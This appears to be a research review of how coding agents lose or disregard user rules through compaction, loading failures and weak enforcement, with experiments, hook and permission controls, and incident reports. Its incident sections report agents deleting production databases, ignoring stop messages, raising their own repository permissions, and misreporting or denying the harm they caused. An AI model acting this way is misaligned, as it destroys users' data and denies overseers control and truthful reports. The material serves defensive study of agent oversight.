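*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on behaviour. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks followed, and then a request to do what the rule prohibited. A program checked the agent's final tool call, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Chen tested seven models on nine rules, three times each, so each model's figures in the table come from 27 sessions per condition.

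| Model | Violations with no rule given | With the rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Two models broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had never received them, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than not stating it. Each figure is based on 27 sessions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Taken together, the models broke the rules less often after compaction than when they had never received them.

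The rules at greatest risk were those a model couldn't have guessed. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five company policies, such as a $100 limit on purchases, but by only 6 points for four general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that would break such safety rules even when they haven't been given the rules. "Don't delete anything until I say so" is more like the company policies, because deleting unused files is normally helpful and a model wouldn't guess that it was forbidden.

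Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using three of the seven models and only the company policies. In the main test, GLM-5.1 had never broken a rule after its own summaries, but it broke rules in 53% of sessions when DeepSeek wrote them. When GLM wrote the summary, no agent broke rules in more than 13% of sessions. The agent mattered as well, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself. Chen therefore slightly overstates the result in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent.

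These tests were harsh in two ways. First, Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summary. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Coding harnesses probably allow longer summaries. Second, every session ended with a request that tested the rule, whereas in ordinary work such a request may never come.

Salle and colleagues checked what happened after compaction in the real sessions. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Among those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) of the constraints that the summary had kept. The difference could be chance, and they don't claim that dropping a constraint caused the violations. An agent may still follow a constraint it has lost, either by default or because it finds a hint in the code. The evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour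 therefore comes from experiments designed to reveal that effect, and nobody has yet shown how much harm the loss does in everyday coding.

### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Compaction can remove a rule without lowering an agent's score. Salle and colleagues ran several models in OpenCode on three benchmarks of long tasks, in which agents replicated research papers, rebuilt existing programs or trained a small language model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference in score.

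The first message in ProgramBench, the program-building benchmark, gives the agent three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Opus 4.6 0.51. These results come from OpenCode, where the summary replaced the whole conversation, so they don't show what the same OpenAI models would lose in Codex.

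Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal is fixed from the start, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is saved on disk. After compaction, the agent can reopen its files to see what it has built and what is missing, but the files don't show that it was supposed to work without the internet. Most scores also measure only the finished product, so an agent loses no points for forgetting a rule about *how* to work.

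Salle and colleagues adjusted the scores by giving every rule-breaking run a zero. The adjusted scores fell as the number of compactions in a run rose, while the ordinary scores stayed level. This is at most suggestive evidence that compaction causes rule-breaking, because runs with more compactions were also longer and gave the agent more time to break a rule. Compaction can't be the main cause for Opus 4.6, since in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs on the two main tasks, it broke a rule before the first compaction.

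### Rules that fade without being deleted

A rule can also lose its effect while its text is still in the context. In McMillan's experiment, for example, agents left out the `// @tracked` comment more often as a session went on. Chen cites a study by Gamage (2026) in which agents broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. According to the study's title, instructions to do something persisted. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed a stated preference less reliably after only a few more turns.

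Fading and deletion can both lead an agent to break a rule, but an experiment can separate them by changing only the summary. Chen did this with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when given the full conversation, but it did so in 60% of sessions when given a summary without the rule. When Chen put the rule back into that summary, the rate returned to zero, so deletion was clearly the cause. However, the full conversation was only about 5,900 tokens long, far shorter than a typical coding session, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a rule fades over 100,000 tokens or more.

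In a long session, a rule may weaken as text accumulates after it, and then a summary may remove it. Compacting earlier should help with the first problem and may help with the second, since in one of Wang and colleagues' settings about 90% of constraints survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. But it also means compacting more often, each time from the previous output. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results can't show which effect would be larger over a whole session.

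### Writing it down, pinning it or repeating it

Anthropic advises moving the rule into CLAUDE.md, which the user can do mid-session. This works well for a lasting rule such as "always use pnpm". But a temporary rule such as "don't delete anything until I say so" will also load in later sessions, and in colleagues' sessions if someone commits the file, unless the user remembers to remove it.

Asking Claude Code to remember the rule has a similar drawback, since auto memory also carries over to later sessions. Only the index reloads, so with an entry like "preferences about deleting files", the agent still has to open the note to find the preference itself.

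A user who knows the rule before starting can pass it with `--append-system-prompt`. Compaction leaves the system prompt unchanged, and the user doesn't have to add the rule to a shared file. In Chen's tests, rules in a protected system message stayed fully effective after compaction, while the violation rate for rules given as a user instruction rose by 50 percentage points. However, people often don't think of such a rule until they are halfway through the work.

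With pinning, the harness keeps a list of rules outside the summary and adds it back after each compaction. Chen's version reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

Chen's harness pinned clearly worded rules, but a real harness must first find the rules among everything else the user types. Wang and colleagues tested that step by having a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any side constraint to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting. When the harness added the list to the summary, agents chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of two-option questions, up from about 54%. Telling the summariser to look for constraints helped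 much less, and retention stayed below 40% on the chat histories.

A list of rules also needs a way to remove them. If a harness pins only the ban and the user later says "go ahead and delete the first ten", the agent will ask for permission it already has. Keeping every user message verbatim, as OpenAI's service does, avoids this by preserving both the ban and the later permission in order. This takes more space, but user messages usually take up much less of a coding session than tool output.

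Repeating the rule needs no support from the harness. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a constraint survived more often when it appeared several times or close to the end of the conversation, and when the user introduced it with the words "This is an important constraint". With one summariser, that phrase raised retention from 9% to 22%, so most constraints were still lost. Repetition is more useful after compaction, when it puts the rule next to the agent's next action and also counters fading. But the user has to notice that compaction has happened, and nobody is there to notice in an unattended session.

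In Claude Code, the user can choose when to compact the conversation by running `/compact` with an instruction about what to keep, such as "keep the rule that you must not delete files without my permission". Naming the rule should work better than a general request to keep constraints, which leaves the model to determine which rules matter.

Saving the whole conversation to a file is the least promising remedy. Salle and colleagues tried it, giving the file's location in the summary, and it didn't improve task scores. They didn't measure whether agents recovered lost rules that way, but an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to search an old transcript for it.

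## Rules enforced by the environment

Compaction can remove a rule from the model's context, but not from the harness's settings or a project's server. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration", because the model reads them and then decides what to do. When software enforces a rule, the rule applies whatever the model decides, even if the model never received it.

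### Where software can stop an action

The simplest control is a permission setting, which compares an action with a pattern. Claude Code's permission rules allow an action, deny it or make the harness ask the user first. Codex has similar rules for commands that would run outside the sandbox (a restricted area with limited access to files and the network). Each rule specifies the opening words of a command and a decision: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If several rules match, the strictest applies. In OpenAI's own setup, Codex can view pull requests without approval, while rules block certain dangerous commands or require a person to approve them.

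When a pattern isn't enough, a developer can write a hook that runs a script before the tool call. One of Anthropic's examples works like this:

1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder.
2. The harness finds a hook registered for `rm` commands and passes it the details of the call.
3. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny" with a reason.
4. The harness doesn't run the command, and gives the model the reason.

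If the script has no objection, it returns nothing and the harness continues with its normal permission checks.

Users can change their own permissions and hooks, so organisations can install settings that users can't override. An administrator can use Anthropic's admin console to forbid particular actions for everyone and stop users from bypassing the permission system. OpenAI distinguishes requirements, which are fixed, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the user. Organisations can also deploy a managed CLAUDE.md to the same machines, but its instructions are text that the model has to interpret.

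Other controls don't depend on the contributor's harness. Continuous integration (CI) runs automatic checks on each proposed change. Maintainers can refuse to merge a change until the checks pass, and can also require a person's approval. Open-source projects depend on these controls because they don't administer their contributors' machines. A project can include hooks in its repository, but according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex runs them only if the contributor has trusted the project and reviewed each hook. This caution is sensible because a hook is somebody else's program running on the contributor's computer.

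### When a refusal states the rule

An agent can also learn a rule from a blocked action. It receives the reason as the result of the failed call, when the rule matters, and doesn't need to have found the rule beforehand. OpenAI advises anyone who forbids a command to name the alternative, as in "Use `rg` instead of `grep`". In Anthropic's guide, a hook that protects sensitive files returns the protected pattern that the model's edit matched, so that the model can try something else.

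Hooks can deliver a rule without blocking an action. For example, a Claude Code hook can add the right test command to the context after the model edits a file. Anthropic recommends plain statements such as "This repo uses `bun test`", because the model may mistake text worded like a system command for a prompt injection. Both Claude Code and Codex run session-start hooks again after compaction, so these hooks can restore a rule each time. Codex adds the text from these hooks as developer context, which ranks above AGENTS.md.

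Reshabh Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026) tested whether specific refusals improve compliance. The ContextCov program turns the lines of an instruction file into automatic checks on commands and code. In an illustration based on Microsoft's VS Code, an agent tries a forbidden compile command. The refusal message contains the rule, "NEVER use npm run compile", and an instruction to check the build task's output instead.

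In the experiment, GPT-5.2 ran in OpenCode on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In every condition, the agent had an AGENTS.md file that a model had compiled from the project's existing documents and settings.

| Feedback during the task | Results without violations | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
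| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

Both kinds of feedback allowed up to five rounds of correction, so extra attempts alone don't explain ContextCov's result. But the same checks provided both the feedback and the scores, so an agent could score well by satisfying a check that misrepresented its rule. Human reviewers accepted about 83% of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code.

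Every agent already had the rules, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent first learns a rule from a refusal. The feedback messages in RepoComplianceBench come closer to testing this, because most of the agents that received them had never opened the policy. The messages got GPT-5.3-Codex to run the missing checks every time, but they seldom got any agent to withdraw a banned contribution.

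### One rule in three forms

Anthropic gives "Run `npm test` before committing" as an example of a well-written instruction, but also says that anything that *must* happen before every commit should be a hook. A project can enforce much the same requirement when it merges a change.

| | Line in an instruction file | Hook before `git commit` | Merge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know the rule | The model, when it commits | The person who writes the hook | The maintainers who set up the check |
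| When it acts | When the model chooses to follow it | Before the harness runs the commit command | After the contributor submits the change and before it is merged |
| How it can fail | The line doesn't load, is out of date or has no effect on the model | The hook doesn't load, the script fails or the agent commits by another route | The tests miss the fault, or someone with sufficient rights overrides the check |

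Claude Code blocks an action when a hook exits with code 2. By default, it treats code 1 as an error in the hook and lets the action go ahead. Test programs usually report failure with code 1, so a developer who simply registers `npm test` as the hook may find that commits go through even when tests fail.

A mistyped path or a timeout also lets the commit through. Most hooks have ten minutes to finish, so a hook that ran the full test suite of a project like opshin, which takes more than 20 minutes, would time out and every commit would go through. Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set `onFailure` to `block`, which stops the commit in all these cases. opshin would then also have to raise the time limit, or no commit would succeed.

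The merge check serves the rule's purpose by keeping untested code out of the project, but an agent can still break the rule as written by committing untested code to its own branch. Because the check runs late, the agent's session may have ended by the time a check fails, and then somebody has to start another one to fix the problem.

### One rules file, four agents

Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested how agents respond to one page of written rules. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code in October 2026, before the main run, and reported the results in November. Four agents extended small web applications in three steps. They worked with no rules file, a 278-word rules file for payment and healthcare software, or a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri turned off the tools' permission prompts and scored the work with tests the agents couldn't see.

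| Agent | Hidden tests passed with no file | With the rules file | With the neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score fell because two rules conflicted on these tasks. One rule was to require a unique key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request doesn't take effect twice. The other was to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex required the key even where the task hadn't mentioned one, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. The other three agents mostly followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points.

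The tests reflected Dhuri's reading, but Codex's was defensible, particularly since the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Each combination ran only once, and the loss came from 6 of Codex's 12 repositories, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about Codex in general. The result does show that the same written rule can lead different agents to build different software. Dhuri also found no real bugs of the kinds the study checked for, with or without the file, so there were none for the file to prevent.

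Enforcing "run the tests before committing" probably wouldn't have caught Codex's mistake. The tests it added passed in all 36 steps it completed with the rules file, because they matched how it had interpreted the rules. In 11 of those steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A person comparing the work with the original request would have been more likely to notice the extra requirement.

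In a second part of the study, three agents faced boundaries such as a service that refused their request. A gate, which is a filter between the agent and the service, blocked prohibited requests. The agents rarely tried to cross a boundary, and the gate stopped every attempt it was set up to catch. When the service refused a request, the agent nearly always stopped and reported the refusal. At another boundary, one agent kept trying after the gate refused it.

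These results come from only 15 runs per condition at each boundary. An error in Dhuri's script also left the gate active at every gated boundary, both with the rules file and without any file. The study therefore can't show whether the file changes how often agents cross those boundaries when nothing stops them. The gate itself worked only because Dhuri could list the prohibited requests in advance.

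### Rules that a check can't express

Many written rules have no built-in setting that enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. A model identified 870 security rules among the lines that contained words such as "never" or "must". By the strictest standard, which two people applied to a sample, 4.4% had a control that covered the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions. By the model's looser matching, the figure was 16.6%.

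A rule such as "do not run rails credentials" names a command, so a permission setting can enforce the rule by blocking that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" is harder to enforce, because permission settings match commands and file paths but don't check what is in a commit. "Delete the team only after all members have shut down" depends on the state of a running system, which the harness can't check.

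The figure is low partly because Yan excluded hooks and CI checks, which require extra code. Such checks can enforce some of the other rules. For example, a program that scans commits for secrets can enforce the second rule reasonably well. The main difficulty for developers is that enforceable and unenforceable rules look alike in the file. Yan suggests that harnesses show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

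Some rules need judgement, no matter what code a team writes to enforce them. VS Code's instructions prohibit one component from using another's stored data just to make a change, and a check would have to work out which component owns the data and why the code uses it. ContextCov gives such rules to a model and issues only warnings, since the model may be wrong. These made up 93 of its 788 checks. Claude Code also has hooks that prompt a model for a decision. They ensure that a model is consulted every time, but its decision can still be wrong.

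Even a simple rule needs interpreting before a program can enforce it. ContextCov treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm, yarn and bun throughout the repository, although the rule's author may have meant only one folder. Reshabh Sharma prefers such false alarms to missed violations because a developer can correct a false alarm. When an agent is working unattended, though, no developer is there to lift the block.

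### Actions and settings that a check misses

A check applies only to the actions that trigger it. OpenAI calls Codex's pre-tool hooks "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hooks also don't yet intercept every shell command. Until version 2.1.314, Claude Code's hooks for shell commands didn't run when the model started a command through the separate Monitor tool. For an absolute ban, Anthropic recommends a permission rule instead of a hook's command filter, because the filter is only approximate.

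Patterns can also be too narrow. A Codex rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match the command when an option comes between `pr` and `view`. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a network rule for `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, so an allowlist can block an address that its author meant to permit.

Settings files have their own version of the discovery problem, because the harness must find and load them before they can enforce anything:

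- Codex skips a changed hook until the user reviews it again, so a maintainer who corrects a hook's definition switches it off for every contributor who hasn't yet approved the new version.
- A hook that refers to its script by a relative path can fail when the user starts Codex in a subfolder.
- Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings file on the user's own computer, so personal hooks stored there don't apply.
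- Codex doesn't distribute the scripts for managed hooks. An organisation has to install them separately, and a setting alone does nothing if the script is missing.

Copying a hook from one coding agent to another is risky. A Claude Code hook can return "ask", which makes the harness consult the user. Codex doesn't support "ask" before a tool call, so it reports an error and continues with the call. The safest way to check a hook is to try, in each agent the team uses, a harmless action that the hook should block.

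### Choosing between text and enforcement

The environment can enforce a rule only if a program can recognise a violation from the command, the file path or the proposed change. Otherwise, the rule has to remain text, and a person should review the result when a mistake would matter.

If a program can recognise a violation, the choice of control depends on how soon the violation does harm. Deleting data or rotating a key takes effect immediately, so a permission setting or a hook has to catch the action before it runs. A fault that stays within a proposed change can wait for a merge check, which covers every contributor whatever tool they use.

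An enforced rule should also be in the instruction file if learning it late would waste work. An agent told at the start which modules may depend on each other can design its code accordingly, but if it learns this only when a check rejects the finished code, it may have to rewrite it. The check is usually enough for formatting, because a program can often correct the code in seconds.

| Rule | Where to put it | Reason |
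|---|---|---|
| Run `make test-payments` after changing payments code | The payments instruction file and a merge check | The agent needs the command while it works, and a program can check the result |
| Notify the security channel before rotating API keys | The root instruction file and a permission setting that asks the user | The harness can recognise the command but not whether anyone sent the notice |
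| Disclose AI help | AGENTS.md, a merge check for the disclosure and human review | A program can find the statement but can't judge whether it is true |
| Choose clear names over short ones | The instruction file and human review | The rule requires judgement |
| No AI contributions | AGENTS.md and human review before merging | Agents rarely decline the work, even when they have the rule |

When a rule exists both as text and as a check, someone has to update both. If a team changes its test command but forgets to update a hook that blocks on failure, the hook will stop the next commit and the team will find out straight away. An outdated line in CLAUDE.md may go unnoticed for months. Reshabh Sharma considers this an advantage of enforcement, because a wrongly blocked action makes the developer correct either the rule or the work.

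## What user reports and incidents show

A careful user report can show how a failure happened, but not how common it is, because users don't file reports when a rule loads and the agent follows it. The user has usually seen the failure once, in a project that few other people can inspect, whereas a researcher can add or remove a rule and count what changes. The most useful reports give the tool's version, the rule's location and a record of what the harness loaded, so readers can work out which step failed.

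### Rules that never reached the model

In the Cursor forum post *Rules not taken into account when agent runs in a new worktree*, Lukasz Fiszer reported that the agent did not follow a project's rules when it ran in a new worktree. Fiszer was using version 3.7.36, built on 13 June 2026. Cursor's "Context Usage" report for the worktree session had no section for rules. When Fiszer ran the same prompt in the same repository without a worktree, the agent read the rules and applied them. A reply in the thread confirmed the fault.

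The two runs differed only in their working environment, and the rules were missing from the context report. The failure therefore occurred at loading and was not caused by bad wording. Szypowicz used the same kind of comparison to trace a skipped AGENTS.md to the telemetry setting.

Personal rules files that Git doesn't track are also missing from a new worktree unless the user copies them. Mill (2026), in *keeping Claude Code context in worktrees*, describes a script that copies the untracked `.claude` folder into each new worktree. Mill also wanted the script to mark the new folder as trusted, so that Claude Code wouldn't ask every time, but found no reasonable way to do it. Because the copies are separate files, editing a rule in one worktree doesn't change it in the others.

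A coding agent can find a rules file without loading its text. In the Google forum thread *Claude model error after short use*, a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents, asked why the agent needed reminding to read its rules files. A reply said that Antigravity sends the model a map of the project's folders and file names with every message, but the model has to call a tool to get a file's full contents.

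Codex's size limit can remove rules without the user noticing. Vaughan (2026), in *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem*, writes that Codex cuts the text with no warning on screen or in the log, and that users then blame the model. Vaughan believes this affects many people, although Zarzycki's census suggests that root files alone seldom reach the limit. A long global file and several nested ones could still reach it together. The user would probably then report that Codex ignores its rules, and anyone counting such reports would record the wrong cause.

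Instructions for subagents can also silently fail to load. One user kept several agent definitions (files that describe specialised subagents) in `~/.claude/agents/`, but Claude Code 2.1.42 loaded only the last one in alphabetical order. Definitions in the project's own `.claude/agents/` folder loaded normally, and the previous version did not have the fault. The user found the pattern by pressing Claude to run tests, and the diagnosis is useful to the extent that a person can repeat those tests.

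The displays users rely on can be wrong too. In Codex CLI 0.120.0, `/status` showed no AGENTS.md in a project that had one, although the agent seemed to follow the file. Either the display was faulty or the model had opened the file on its own.

### Rules that the user had stated

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Claude Code issue from 30 September 2025 in which the user gave the rule in the conversation. While patching a live service hosted by Cloudflare, the user told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, and the service wouldn't start. The agent then reported that it had reverted the change and that Git showed no differences, but the change was still there. It also added a library without checking that it worked in Cloudflare's environment, and the service crashed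 until the user rolled it back.

Discovery can't have failed here, because the user typed the rule. But a compaction could have removed the rule from the context before the agent touched the file. The quoted passages include no record of the context, so we can't be sure that the agent failed to follow a rule that was still there.

When Claude Code loads an instruction file and the model doesn't follow a line in it, Anthropic says the wording is the likely cause. But better wording can't fully solve the problem, because the agents in McMillan's experiment often failed to follow an instruction even when it was a single short, unambiguous line.

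*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of AI systems apparently working against their users. In one report, a Gemini coding agent pushed code directly to a production repository, even though its system instructions prohibited committing or pushing without the user's permission. Harnesses normally keep system instructions in the context for the whole session, so the model probably had this rule but didn't follow it.

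Another Gemini agent in the collection edited a GitHub workflow file and changed its own permission for the repository's contents from read to write. A permission setting gives little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out the agent on Replit, a platform for building apps by chat. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that during a "code and action freeze", the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* listing includes the event as Incident 1152 and adds that the agent reportedly invented test results and data.

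Lemkin had given the instruction repeatedly, so it must have been in the context at some point. Whether it was still there when the deletion happened is unknown, and only Replit's logs could settle it. The agent's later statements are not reliable enough to replace them. It told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

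Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) showed in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* how such a deletion can happen even when the rule is in the agent's context. They rebuilt the situation offline, put the code freeze in the system prompt and asked agents to fix a bug. The project's tests used the live database, so an agent that ran `make test` to check its fix erased 1,206 records. Current models erased the live records in about half of the sessions. They lost nothing in 15 matched control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

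A code freeze doesn't obviously forbid running tests, and the agents seem not to have connected the command with the loss of data. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions the researchers examined from their various reconstructions, a tool output had already shown the danger, but the agent never mentioned it in its own text before acting.

They then tested several additions on the scenarios in which each model had most often caused harm:

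| Addition | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note stating the danger | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the danger and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit scenario, the most effective note was that the tests drop the production database. An agent can therefore cause harm even when the project has loaded its rule and the user has repeated it, because the agent also has to recognise that a particular command would break the rule. A rule such as "do not change production data" is likely to work better if the maintainer adds which commands change it.

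The reconstruction shows only a possible cause of Lemkin's data loss, because public reports leave out most of the conversation before the deletion. The harm is also not inevitable, since Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 asked for permission and erased nothing in three sessions each.

### The OpenClaw deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison describes her screenshots, in which she typed "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent carried on. Yue ran to the computer to stop it.

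Yue's explanation is that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction from the context before the agent acted. The later experiment modelled on this kind of case produced the same behaviour, so her explanation is plausible, but she wasn't certain of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she recalls deleting all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's Markdown files and says she may have missed something. If one remained and the harness reloaded it after compaction, the agent would have had an instruction to be proactive but no longer the one to wait.

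Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them until the current commands finished, or the model may have received them and continued. Users evidently can't rely on a chat message to stop an agent in an emergency. *Scheming in the wild* describes a similar failure, in which another OpenClaw agent published malicious packages to NPM, the public registry for JavaScript code, and kept acting after its user told it to stop.

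Accounts of Yue's case differ on the damage. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Wang, Alam and colleagues reported that it deleted more than 200 emails, and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete.

### PocketOS and a later case

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, its cloud provider, removed the backups as well. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) when it ran into an obstacle and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The deletion took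 nine seconds. Railway later helped recover the data.

It is unknown whether a rule against destructive commands was in the agent's context. Crane asked the agent why it had acted and presented its answer as a written confession. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot. When a model explains an earlier action, it writes new text from whatever is in its context at that point, and an angry question can shape the answer. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked agents' final messages against the actual state of the files and services. The messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

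The better-documented cause is an access token that the agent found. PocketOS hadn't realised the token could delete production volumes. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion, whatever rules the agent had read.

In July 2026, some agents in OpenAI's own security evaluations had impossible tasks and began asking each other for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No rule had forbidden messaging, so Wang, Alam and colleagues added one in one version of their reconstruction of the incident. Of the 50 agents that couldn't finish their task alone, 39 posted on the board anyway. The rule was certainly in their context, but the agents ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a sentence about scoring in their prompt may have encouraged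 them to post.

### What the collections count

Several groups have systematically collected records of failures. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,864 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched the logs of 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Wang, Alam and colleagues classified 199 incidents from news stories, company statements and security disclosures.

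| Collection | Broken instructions | Lost rules or context |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas: 547 safety failures | 221 (40.4%) | 89 (16.3%) with "contextual forgetting" |
| Tang and colleagues: 16,118 objections | 38.3% | 4.3% |
| Zhang, Uddin and colleagues: 3,864 bugs | 145 (3.8%) | 38 (1.0%) from compaction; 26 (0.7%) from handling of instructions or memory |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues: 199 incidents | 8 (4.0%) | No such category |

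The share of broken instructions ranges from 4% to 40%, largely because the groups collected different things. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues mostly studied ordinary engineering bugs, such as failed connections, and don't normally count a model's occasional mistakes as bugs. Many of the 199 incidents are attacks that security researchers staged. Al Hasan and Biswas removed setup errors, so their total may exclude rules that failed to load because of a wrong path or setting.

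The categories don't correspond neatly to discovery, loading and compliance either. In one example of "contextual forgetting", an agent relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working system. The agent had loaded outdated text, not lost a rule. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding sessions that users disliked, has separate classes for not following instructions and for making unrequested changes, but an agent that edits a file its user had placed off limits could belong in both.

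Tang and colleagues come closest to separating lost rules from disregarded ones. They attribute 36.5% of episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3% to lost context. Some episodes in the first group may belong in the second, because the logs record the conversation but not the full input that the harness built for each step. If compaction had removed a rule, a reader of the log would still see the user stating it and could conclude that the agent had received it. The cause labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 65% of a sample, and the log didn't reveal a cause for 26.9% of all episodes.

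In the same logs, developers' objections became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned broken constraints. That share was also higher in command-line tools (49.5%) than in code editors (32.3%). Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents for different work.

Public reports overrepresent severe failures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures they collected (60%) as high or critical in severity. In the session logs, 90.5% of episodes led only to lost effort or trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The two severity scales differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. Session logs also miss failures, because a failure shows up in them only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat. Omitting a required disclosure from a pull request breaks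 nothing on the developer's machine, so this failure could be common and still hardly appear in any of these collections.
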